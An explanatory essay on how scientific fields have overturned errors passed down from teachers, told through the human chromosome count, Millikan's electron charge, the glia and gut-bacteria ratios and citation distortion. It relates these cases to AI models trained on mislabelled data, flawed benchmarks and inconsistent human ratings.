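# How scientific fields overturn errors inherited from their teachers, and what carries over to AI models trained on flawed supervision

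## What is an inherited error, and what can correct it when nobody has the answer?

An inherited error is a false belief that a learner picks up from a teacher, a textbook or a set of training examples. Everyone who learned from the same source is likely to share it, unlike a mistake that one learner makes alone. Scientists learn most of what they know from other people, so every field passes on some errors along with its knowledge. For more than thirty years, biologists taught that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46.

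Whole fields have come to know better than the people who trained them, even though nobody could give them the right answer. It is not obvious how. A pupil whose only source is one teacher learns the teacher's errors along with the truths, and loses marks for doubting the errors. The pupil should end up no more accurate than the teacher, and probably a little less, since pupils also mishear and forget, so knowledge should decay over several generations of such teaching.

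In *What is Science?*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1969) traced inherited errors to the way humans learn. People can pass on experience faster than they forget it, so knowledge accumulates across generations. Feynman said this collective memory "had a disease in it", because people also hand down prejudices and odd beliefs. His cure was to doubt what the past hands down and check it again by direct experience, a habit he offered as his best definition of science. This is only a start, because nobody can recheck everything, and Feynman himself asked for a "delicate balance of respect and disrespect" towards the past. Whoever does the rechecking also learned how to check from somebody, quite possibly from the teacher whose claim is in doubt.

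### Checking without an answer key

An answer key is a source of correct answers, independent of the teacher, for grading a learner's answers. Machine-learning researchers also call it external ground truth. The solutions at the back of a schoolbook are an answer key if the teacher did not write them. With a key, correcting an inherited error is trivial. Researchers at the edge of what is known do not have one, and what they have instead depends on their field.

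Experimental scientists can at least test their ideas against nature, but the result comes as a reading on an instrument, and somebody must decide whether the instrument was working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a correct result is one that comes from a properly working apparatus, which in turn is one that gives correct results. The sociologist Harry Collins named this circle the experimenters' regress.

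Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported gravitational waves that six other experiments failed to detect. Collins held that no formal test could decide between them, and that physicists settled the matter by negotiation, influenced by their careers and interests. Allan Franklin, who writes on the philosophy of experiment, disagrees. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs. They tried Weber's analysis method on their own data and still found nothing. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method missed such pulses. Weber himself admitted to a programming error that had generated spurious coincidences between two detectors. Franklin has the stronger argument in this case, because this evidence would count for anyone, whatever their career. A weaker version of Collins's point still holds, since Franklin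 concedes that results sometimes pass all the usual checks and later turn out to be wrong.

Much of the critics' strength came from independent checks, meaning second routes to the same result that do not share the first route's likely sources of error. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives the example of dense bodies inside cells, which biologists see as the same pattern of dots through ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. These microscopes work on different physical principles and go wrong in different ways, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false dots. Their agreement counts as evidence even if nobody knows beforehand that any one of them is reliable.

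Mathematicians can't run an experiment to test a theorem, so they check it with more mathematics. They can go through the proof again, or work out what else would follow from the theorem and see whether that contradicts something already proved. In one respect this is stronger than experiment. If a supposed theorem contradicts what the axioms imply, the contradiction can always be derived, although it may be years before anyone does so. Number theorists accepted a false theorem of Wilhelm Grunwald's from 1933 to 1948. A false belief about the world, however, may not contradict anything else. No law of biology rules out humans having 48 chromosomes, so correcting that error took a careful recount.

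### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Averaging repeated measurements reduces some errors but not others. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably between repetitions, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages out to zero. If a bathroom scale's needle trembles, averaging ten weighings will reduce the random error. If the scale also reads two kilos heavy, the average will still be about two kilos too high. The same distinction applies to beliefs and exam marks. Random errors vary from case to case and tend to cancel when many cases are combined, while systematic errors recur in the same direction or on the same kind of case.

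Random error is a departure from the average of endless repetitions, which an experimenter can estimate just by repeating the measurement. Systematic error is a departure from the true value, or from a standard good enough to stand in for it. Repeated weighings can therefore show the scale's owner how much its readings vary, but not how far their average is from the true weight.

Inherited errors are mostly systematic. If a teacher has the wrong number, the whole class learns it, so polling the students won't correct the error.

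### Three graders

A small calculation shows what this costs. Three graders mark answers as right or wrong, each of them errs on 30% of the answers, and the majority decides. Suppose that they err independently, so that one grader's mistake makes the others no more and no less likely to be mistaken. The majority fails when all three err or when exactly two do:

- all three err: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027
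- exactly two err: 3 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.189
- the majority errs: 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, or 21.6%

The factor of 3 is there because any one of the three graders could be the one who is right. If all three instead copied their verdicts from one teacher who is wrong on 30% of the answers, they would always agree, so the majority would also be wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single grader.

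| | Three independent graders | Three who copied one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 21.6% | 30% |
| All three agree | 37% | 100% |
| Verdict is right when all three agree | 92.7% | 70% |

An outsider without an answer key can see only how often the graders agree, and by that measure the copyists look better. The independent graders disagree on 63% of the answers, and each disagreement shows which answer should be checked again. When they do agree, their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

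Adding graders helps only if they are independent. With five independent graders, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. A thousand people who all copy one grader are still wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than three independent graders. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

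Both conditions matter. If three independent graders each err 60% of the time, their majority errs 64.8% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Independence is also easy to lose, even without copying. Voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, and any of these can push them all the same way. Suppose three graders have never met and do well on most answers, but a textbook they all used misleads them about a particular 30%. Each works alone and in good faith, and the majority is again wrong on 30% of the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension in the theory itself. People may be right more often than not over all the questions they face and still be mostly wrong where the shared evidence misleads them, which is where inherited errors do their damage.

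### How a model learns, and where errors get in

An AI model that writes text, called a language model, is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training shows the network examples and changes the weights so that its output comes closer to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an immense quantity of material, much of it from the internet, and train it mostly to predict how a text continues. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a task. Each example usually carries a label, the answer the model should reproduce, such as "invoice" for a scanned invoice. Developers also have people rate the model's answers and reward it for the kind that raters prefer. For mathematics and computer code, they can often reward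 correctness directly, because a program can check the result or run the code.

Elsewhere, a "mistake" in training is any departure from the example. Training moves the model's weights towards the label even when the label is false and the model was right to depart from it.

Wrong labels are common enough to matter. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of a collection from tobacco litigation that researchers use to train and test document classifiers. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of page. The best published model matches the labels 98.8% of the time. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels as the rest, a flawless classifier would score only about 89.5%, and the published model must be reproducing close to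 nine in ten of the wrong labels. Some of that may be memorization, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

The answer keys themselves can be wrong. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with reference answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that benchmark builders copy items from older benchmarks, along with their mistakes. According to one faulty reference answer they found, etiquette calls for women to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

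Even expert human raters can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers about mental health. Their agreement on how well an answer kept to proper boundaries was 0.087, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Adding raters would help if these differences were random, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which the variation between raters often has a structure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that inconsistent ratings lean in particular directions. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Much of this evidence concerns preferences, where it is not always clear that there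 is a correct answer.

The teacher may also be another model. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a more powerful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this cannot directly advance the best models, since it requires a better model as the teacher. Researchers have also trained strong models on the outputs of weaker ones, and the student can be more accurate than its teacher, which they call weak-to-strong generalization.

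Training data also contains errors from official texts that have since been corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public legal dataset for 2,082 passages of EU law that the EU had since corrected, and found the uncorrected wording for 95.5% of them. The uncorrected French text of one directive, for instance, requires records to go back at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. A scientific dataset held about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them it contained no mention of the retraction. Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections. When a model chose one version, it chose the erroneous one 45% of the time, though Gracia does not show that those answers came from these datasets. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying in the study, so the finer figures deserve some caution.

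In Gracia's follow-up test, models shown the two versions side by side picked the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a note said which was the correction, the four larger models picked it at least 99% of the time. They could use information about which text applied, but they didn't have it without the note. Looking up the original publication would not have helped, because it contains the error.

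A biologist who suspects a textbook is wrong can check it with a microscope, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to fit examples its developers chose. The model may still be able to correct inherited errors, because the biologist has no answer key either and learned to use the microscope from the people who wrote the textbook. What made correction possible in the fields that managed it, and does it require anything that a model in training lacks?

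## Do trained observers see what they were taught to expect?

Feynman's remedy for inherited error was to check the claim again by direct experience. Trained microscopists did this for the human chromosome number by counting chromosomes in real cells, and they still got it wrong. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that at least 40 studies between 1923 and 1956 confirmed a count of 48. The correct number is 46, so the error persisted even though observers had only about fifty objects to count.

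### How the count settled at 48

Chromosomes, the bodies in a cell's nucleus that carry its genes, appear under a microscope as separate rods only while the cell is dividing. *Human Chromosomes* (Kevles, 1985) describes how hard it was to catch them in that state. The earliest counters used corpses, often of executed criminals, and counted about 24 because chromosomes clump together soon after death. In 1912 the Belgian cytologist Hans von Winiwarter used fresh tissue from surgery instead and counted 47 in men and 48 in women.

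Theophilus Painter, of the University of Texas, got fresh tissue from the testes of three patients castrated at the state mental institution in Austin. In his first report, in 1921, he put the human chromosome number between 45 and 48, probably 46 or 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (Balderman and Lichtman, 2011) quotes his remark that the clearest cells so far showed only 46. Yet by mid-1921 he was telling a colleague that the best counts were 48, and he gave that figure in his full paper of 1923.

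Painter had some grounds for settling on 48. Men have an X and a Y chromosome, so the total ought to be even, which ruled out von Winiwarter's 47 but not 46. Painter also counted 24 in the cells that go on to form sperm, which carry half the set. But he made that count himself from the same kind of slide, so it was not an independent check. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* recounts that other researchers of the day were sure there were 23 pairs, which is the correct number.

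Cytologists could read either number from the slides. They cut the tissue into thin sections, and the blade often passed through a nucleus, leaving some of its chromosomes in one section and some in the next. They added the counts from each section, so a chromosome cut in two could be counted twice. Within a section, the chromosomes lay across one another, which Kevles compares to noodles in a soup, and an L shape might be one bent chromosome or two straight ones.

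Painter knew that hopes could influence a count. In a 1924 paper, apparently on monkeys, Painter described finishing each drawing of a cell before counting what was in it. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, quote this precaution and Painter's response to a drawing that contained 50 elements. Painter reasoned that the knife had probably cut some of the chromosomes in two. This may well have been correct, but a drawing with 48 elements might also have contained cut chromosomes, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them.

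### Better slides, same number

In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, a postdoctoral researcher in Galveston, Texas, was growing cells from fetal spleen when he found some slides with the chromosomes well spread. It took him months to find out why. Somebody had apparently washed those cells in a solution with too little salt, so water entered the cells, swelled them and pushed the chromosomes apart. Cytologists call this hypotonic treatment. The slides gave the best view of human chromosomes that anyone in the West had had, but Hsu still counted 48. Balderman and Lichtman report that he counted 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11.

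Hsu later recalled, "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48" (quoted in Kevles). Makino and Hughes also discovered hypotonic treatment independently that same year, and Ferguson-Smith notes that they miscounted too.

An honest observer can produce such figures just by being careful in the wrong places. Suppose that the chromosomes on a slide are tangled enough that a count of a cell with 46 comes out as 46 half the time, as 48 a fifth of the time, and as some other number otherwise. A cytologist who counts every cell once will report 46 more often than anything else. A second cytologist counts again whenever the result isn't 48, makes at most three attempts, and keeps the last one. If the attempts are independent, the second cytologist's results are:

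- 48 recorded: 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.488
- 46 recorded: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

Rechecking raises the share of counts of 48 from 20% to 49% and makes the wrong number the most common one, even though the second cytologist never invents a count and works harder than the first.

The false total of 48 also spoiled other people's research. In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch, in London, counted 24 chromosomes in the sex cells of a man with Down's syndrome. That was half of 48, which implied that the syndrome had nothing to do with chromosome number. Half of the correct total, 46, is 23, so the same count would have suggested one extra chromosome, which is the actual cause. Researchers in Paris found the extra chromosome in 1958. In 1955 the physician Paul Polani and a colleague counted 45 chromosomes in one sample from their study of women with Turner's syndrome, who typically have a single X chromosome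 and a total of 45. They mistrusted the count partly because a cell with one chromosome missing from 48 would still have 47.

### Forty-six

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, wanted to describe the shapes of human chromosomes and were not trying to check the number either. They combined four techniques to see the chromosomes better. They grew lung cells from four embryos in culture to get plenty of dividing cells. They added colchicine, a plant extract that stops cells halfway through division and makes the chromosomes contract. They shortened the hypotonic treatment to a minute or two, because they thought Hsu's version blurred the outlines. Finally, they squashed the cells flat under glass instead of slicing them, so that all the chromosomes lay uncut in one plane.

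In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), Tjio and Levan reported 46 chromosomes in 261 of the 265 cells they had counted, and wrote that they were surprised. They had left out cells with lower counts, which looked damaged, but leaving out low counts can only raise the typical number, so it can't have turned 48 into 46. Arnason's *50 years after* (2006) examined a laboratory logbook which suggests that Levan made the first preliminary counts of 46 a few days before Christmas 1955. Tjio and Levan's paper is dated 26 January 1956.

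In the spring of 1955, before Tjio and Levan made their count, their colleagues Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells from embryos. They stopped the study because they could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan heard about this only after reaching their own conclusion, so the two groups arrived at 46 separately, in different tissues, while both expected 48.

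Tjio and Levan also re-examined photographs that had been in print for years. They thought that many of these, including an excellent one by Hsu in a 1953 book, fitted a count of 46 chromosomes better than 48.

The field then corrected the count quickly. Tjio and Levan would not claim 46 for the whole species until somebody had checked the testis, the tissue Painter had used. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did that within the year and confirmed the new number. Hsu published a correction in 1957.

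### Poor slides or expectation?

Kottler's *From 48 to 46: Cytological Technique, Preconception, and the Counting of Human Chromosomes* (1974), a history of the episode, names both possible causes in its subtitle. Poor technique and preconception would affect the counts differently. If poor slides were the whole explanation, one would expect counts to scatter above and below 46 and move towards it as the slides improved. Instead they stayed at 48, even with Hsu's better slides.

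A fault in technique could still produce a systematic error. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, proposes that a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes made it look like two pairs joined end to end, which would add exactly two chromosomes to the count. This does not explain why Painter's clearest cells showed 46 or why Hsu had trouble reaching a count of 48.

Expectation can't be the whole explanation either, because Tjio and Levan held the same belief as everyone else and still counted 46, as did their colleagues who worked with the liver cells. Most likely, poor slides made miscounting easy, and the accepted number determined which wrong count people reached. Once the chromosomes lay flat and separate, counting them took too little interpretation for expectation to affect the result.

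The sociologist Aryn Martin goes further in *Can't any body count?* (2004), arguing that chromosomes become particular, countable objects in the course of being counted, and that techniques, theories and "the things themselves" changed together between the 1920s and the 1950s. But only the cytologists' techniques and decisions changed. Although somebody has to decide what is one chromosome and what is two, the cells of 1923 had 46 by any standard that cytologists have since been able to apply, and Painter's best slides already suggested that number.

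Martin and Lynch's more useful point is that ambiguity lets counts drift towards the expected number, whether that is 48 or 46. This weakens the evidence from the old photographs, because Tjio and Levan looked at them again just after counting 46 chromosomes in hundreds of cells. The liver cells are better evidence because the people who counted their chromosomes were hoping for 48.

Cytologists have since changed the task as well as the slides. In a karyotype they line the chromosomes up in pairs and identify each one, which Martin and Lynch compare to taking attendance instead of estimating a crowd. An observer who expects two copies of each numbered chromosome can see which one has an extra. Karyotyping still requires judgement. One of the two researchers watched a technician working on a prenatal test delete a third copy of chromosome 1 from the screen as a "visitor" from a neighbouring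 cell, because it was slightly blurred and three copies are rare anyway. The second reason came from expectation rather than from the slide, although the test is meant to find unusual chromosomes.

### Did the electron's charge creep upwards?

Physicists' standard example of how expectation affects results comes from Richard Feynman. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low. According to Feynman, each later published value was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right one. He thought physicists looked for a mistake when they got a number far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when they got one close to it.

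Millikan's error began with the air. A small drop falls at a steady speed once the drag of the air balances its weight. The drag on a sphere of radius r moving at speed v is 6πηrv, where η is the viscosity of the air, its resistance to flow. The weight is (4/3)πr³ρg, where ρ is the density of the oil (strictly, less that of the air) and g is the acceleration of gravity. Millikan could not measure such a small radius directly, so it had to come from the speed of the fall:

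- r = √(9ηv / 2ρg)

An electric field E then pulls the charged drop upwards at a speed u. The electric force has to overcome both the weight and the drag, which gives the charge q:

- qE = 6πηr(v + u)

Viscosity enters the calculation twice, directly and through the drop's radius, so the charge varies as η to the power 1.5. If the viscosity value is 0.4% too low, every charge comes out 0.6% too low, which is about the size of Millikan's error. This error was systematic, so measuring more drops would not have reduced it.

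The second method used X-rays and crystals and did not depend on air resistance. If physicists know the wavelength of an X-ray, they can work out the spacing of a crystal's atoms from the angle at which the crystal reflects it. The spacing and the crystal's density give the number of atoms in a mole. Experiments with electrolysis had established how much charge a mole of electrons carries, and dividing that charge by the number of atoms in a mole gives the charge of a single electron.

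At first this method could not check Millikan's value for the electron's charge. Physicists had calculated their X-ray wavelengths from the spacing of crystals, and had used his value to calculate that spacing, so the two results had to agree. They later measured the wavelengths with a ruled grating, a plate with fine lines scratched a known distance apart. This gave them wavelengths that did not depend on Millikan's value.

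SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tested Feynman's story by collecting published values. The table gives some of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb. The last column shows each value's distance from today's value, 1.6022, divided by the uncertainty the physicists stated.

| Year | Method | Charge | Stated uncertainty | Distance from today's value, in stated uncertainties |
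|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Oil drop (Millikan) | 1.592 | 0.0030 | 3.4 |
| 1928 | X-ray | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 |
| 1929 | Review of earlier work | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | 6.9 |
| 1929 | X-ray | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | 0.7 |
| 1931 | X-ray | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | 0.9 |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6023 | 0.00017 | 0.7 |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | 1.3 |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | 6.4 |
| 1951 | Review of earlier work | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | 14 |

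The measurements don't show the step-by-step rise Feynman described. The first two values differ here only because of rounding; both were 4.774 in the unit physicists then used. The measured charge stays flat until 1928, jumps between 1929 and 1931 as X-ray results come in, and then falls slightly. Only the 1929 X-ray value lies between the earlier and later levels, and its uncertainty was wide enough to include the modern figure. The higher of the two 1936 oil-drop values comes from a paper on the viscosity of air.

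Feynman may still have been right that physicists looked less hard for mistakes when their results agreed with Millikan's. The X-ray experiment of 1928 used a new method and matched Millikan's value to four digits, although that value was wrong in the third. The match could be chance, or the physicist could have stopped looking for mistakes once the numbers agreed. SciPython's list is incomplete, and a list of published values cannot show which results people threw away. But the list does count against the idea that physicists edged towards the truth for decades out of deference to Millikan, because they published a nearly correct value within about three years of the first X-ray result on it.

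### How far off are published measurements?

Of the values in the table that missed, the 1951 value is the closest to the truth, but its error is the largest relative to its stated uncertainty, at 14 times. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values of the physical constants with the better values that came later, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They likened this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when they ask people how sure they are of their answers.

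Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did something similar on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing the true value. If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the two disagree by 4 units of uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors follow the usual bell curve, fewer than 5% of pairs should disagree by more than 2 units, and fewer than one in a million by more than 5.

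In particle physics, 16% of pairs disagreed by more than 2 units and 2.4% by more than 5. Medical studies were similar, at 18% and 2.0%. For a small set of fundamental constants, including the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, the figures were 22% and 7.8%. The importance of these constants and the attention they received don't seem to have improved agreement. Bailey found that leaving out the older results made little difference in most fields.

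Bailey also found that physics measurements agree better when they were published close together in time. This suggests that physicists were influenced by expectations based on recent results or were using the same methods, but the data can't show which. Either way, agreement between measurements published close together is weaker evidence than it looks.

Comparisons between laboratories complicate this. Many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results, so they can't be steering toward a known answer. Yet these results disagreed most of all, with 35% of pairs differing by more than 2 units and 12% by more than 5. The samples ranged from food to toxic chemicals, and some are hard to measure, so the contrast with physics is not a clean test. But it does show that observers who don't know what to expect can still be badly wrong. At the US standards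 institute, several measurements of radioactive half-lives disagreed with other people's for years because a ring holding the samples in place had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Painter usually drew first and counted afterwards to try to keep the expected number from influencing his work. Physicists have since developed the idea into blind analysis, in which analysts can't see the result until they have finished deciding how to analyse the data. A common method is to add a secret number, called an offset, to the result.

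Suppose a team measures the electron's charge when the textbooks give 1.592, and its apparatus is good enough to give about 1.602.

1. A computer picks a random offset between −0.020 and +0.020 and keeps it secret. Say it picks −0.013. From then on the computer adds this to every result before anyone sees it.
2. The team takes two sets of measurements. The true results are 1.602 and 1.608, but the screen shows 1.589 and 1.595.
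3. The team can see that the sets differ by 0.006, because both carry the same offset. It looks for the reason and finds that a voltmeter had drifted during the second set. The correction lowers that set by 0.005, to 1.590 on the screen.
4. The team decides which measurements to keep and which corrections to make, writes the decisions down, and promises to publish whatever comes out. The average on the screen is 1.5895.
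5. The computer reveals the offset. Taking away −0.013 gives 1.6025, and the team publishes it.

Without the offset, the team would have seen 1.602 and 1.608, both above the textbook value of 1.592. It would have had a motive to keep looking for corrections that lowered the result, and to stop once the result was close to that value. With the offset, the team doesn't know whether a correction moves the result toward the textbook value or away from it, so it has to judge the correction on its merits. The range of possible offsets must be wide compared with the disagreement, or the team could guess roughly where its result lies.

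The promise to publish is as important as the offset. The three researchers who dropped their liver study had the right number and had not biased their counts towards 48, but they lost confidence in it. Hiding the number for a while would only have delayed that. A team can also undo the benefit of blinding by reopening the analysis when it dislikes the result the computer reveals.

Nobody can add an offset to a count made by eye, but there are other ways to hide the expected number from the observer. Someone could have given Hsu a stack of unlabelled slides, some from humans and some from chimpanzees, which do have 48 chromosomes. Hsu would then not have known which number to look for in any given cell, and his counts could have shown a real difference between the two species.

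Blind analysis prevents errors that depend on the analyst knowing the answer, such as discarding awkward measurements or making corrections until the result looks right. It does not remove errors that were already there. If Carr is right about the narrow point in one pair of chromosomes, a blinded observer would also have counted that pair twice. Had Millikan worked with a hidden offset throughout, he would still have obtained a charge of 1.592, because his value for the viscosity of air was wrong before the experiment began.

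## Why do some errors last for generations?

Cytologists kept counting human chromosomes while they believed there were 48, but other errors have lasted as long or longer because nobody repeated the original measurement, or because there had never been one. Sometimes a researcher found and reported the mistake in print, but others in the field kept teaching the error for another thirty or even three hundred years.

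### Ten glial cells to a neuron

The brain consists mainly of neurons, which carry signals, and glial cells, which support and insulate them. For about half a century, neuroscientists taught that the human brain has ten glial cells for every neuron. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviews 150 years of cell counting and finds that the evidence from brain tissue had always supported a ratio of about one to one. The first calculation, in 1936, gave 1.5 glial cells per neuron, according to *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Glial Numbers Legend* (Verkhratsky and Butt, 2018).

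Before the 1980s, many researchers wrote that there were "perhaps" ten times as many glial cells as neurons. Neuroscientifically Challenged's *How many glial cells are there in the brain?* describes how the "perhaps" disappeared. In the 1960s Holger Hydén, a respected neuroscientist, stated the ratio as a fact, probably thinking of the parts of the brainstem he studied, where glial cells do far outnumber neurons. Others cited him, and in 1985 *Principles of Neural Science*, the best-known textbook in the field, put the ratio at between 10 and 50 to one. A count published the following year found 70 to 80 billion neurons and only 40 to 50 billion glial cells, but hardly anyone noticed it.

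IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have* traces the correction to doubts about the number in a book's title, which led the book's author and Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroanatomist, to invent a new way of counting brain cells. They ground brain tissue into a soup, breaking up the cells but leaving their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops and scaling up gives the total number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from the rest. The method avoids a weakness of counting in thin slices, which is so slow that most researchers had counted only one region, even though the ratio of other cells to neurons differs enormously between regions.

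In 2009 Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues published cell counts for the brains of four men. The table gives the averages that Yuhas and Jabr report in *Know Your Neurons*. The third row is the whole-brain figure minus the figures for the two large regions.

| Part of the brain | Neurons (billions) | Other cells (billions) | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 16.3 | 60.8 | 3.7 |
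| Cerebellum | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Everything else, including the brainstem | 0.7 | 7.7 | about 11 |
| Whole brain | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.0 |

Ten to one is therefore about right for a part of the brain that holds less than 1% of its neurons. Hydén may have been right about his own material, and the error came from applying the ratio to the whole brain.

Some specialists were slow to accept the new count. Ben Barres of Stanford, who was writing the sections on glia for a new edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, told Yuhas and Jabr that glial cells make up at least 80% of the brain's cells. He had checked this figure using old measurements of DNA in the growing brain, but they left out the cerebellum, which holds four-fifths of the neurons. In the table, non-neuronal cells make up 79% of the cortex, so Barres's calculation and the 2009 count agree much better than they seem to.

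The people best placed to notice the error had little reason to look for it. Verkhratsky and Butt, who specialize in glia, admit that their own 2007 textbook repeated the claim that glial cells outnumber neurons ten to one. They describe the ratio as a mantra for researchers who worked on glia when most of the field cared only about neurons. Yuhas and Jabr had also repeated it in an article for *Scientific American*. After readers objected, they searched the literature and could not find one study that directly supported the ratio for the whole human brain.

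The new numbers may be turning into the same kind of error. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely compares the published studies and argues that nobody can properly justify the now standard figure of 86 billion neurons. The estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Even the ends of that range come nowhere near supporting the old ratio, but the range is wide for a number that people quote to two digits.

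### Ten bacteria to a human cell

Biologists also taught, for about forty years, that the bacteria in a human body outnumber its own cells by ten to one. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, traced the bacterial half of this to one sentence from the 1970s. Every paper that gave a source for the number of gut bacteria led back to it. The original author had multiplied the density of bacteria in the gut by the gut's volume, which he took to be a litre:

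- 10¹¹ bacteria per gram × 1,000 grams = 10¹⁴ bacteria

As a rough estimate there is nothing wrong with this. But bacteria are that dense only in the colon, and the stomach and most of the small intestine contain almost none by comparison. Sender and colleagues used scans to put the contents of the colon at about 0.4 litres, and averaged 14 studies to get the density:

- 0.92 × 10¹¹ bacteria per gram × about 415 grams = 3.8 × 10¹³ bacteria

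They also recounted the human cells and got 3.0 × 10¹³, most of them red blood cells. The ten-to-one ratio assumes about 10¹³ human cells, which is within the range that authors usually gave without any measurement. The old figure for bacteria was therefore 2.6 times too high and the one for human cells 3 times too low. Either error would be acceptable in a rough estimate, but together they make the ratio almost eight times too high. The corrected ratio is about 1.3, which is too uncertain to show which kind of cell is in the majority. The majority may even change after a bowel movement, which removes a quarter to a third of the colon's contents.

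One inherited error also affected the correction of the other. In a careful inventory of human cells by type, an earlier team listed three trillion glial cells, a number it calculated from the ratio of ten glial cells to each neuron. Sender and colleagues replaced this with 85 billion.

*Can hypothesis‐driven research survive the sequence‐data deluge?* quotes a June 2012 press release in which the US National Institutes of Health still gave the ten-to-one ratio for bacteria. Neither ratio mattered much to anyone's experiments. A biologist who believes there are ten bacteria per human cell can grow bacteria, sequence them and treat infections without the number affecting the work, so no result prompted anyone to check the source.

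### How repetition comes to look like evidence

When a claim appears in two hundred papers, readers naturally assume that many people have tested it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) examined the evidence behind one such claim. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations connecting them.

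Only ten of the papers contained original data on whether these molecules are abnormally present in the muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from other laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in samples that usually contain thousands of fibres. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data.

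Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain this, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. Its members never cited one of those two again, although they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

Most of the other citations went to papers with no data of their own on the question, such as reviews. Greenberg traced every chain of citations, in which each paper cites the next. Four reviews by a single research group appeared in 95% of these chains, so anyone who followed the references back would almost certainly have come across that group's account of the evidence.

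Claims also became firmer as later papers cited them. One team suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited that work as showing that the deposits come before the damage. Another group looked for a related protein in five patients. It found none in three of them and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this result as confirmation.

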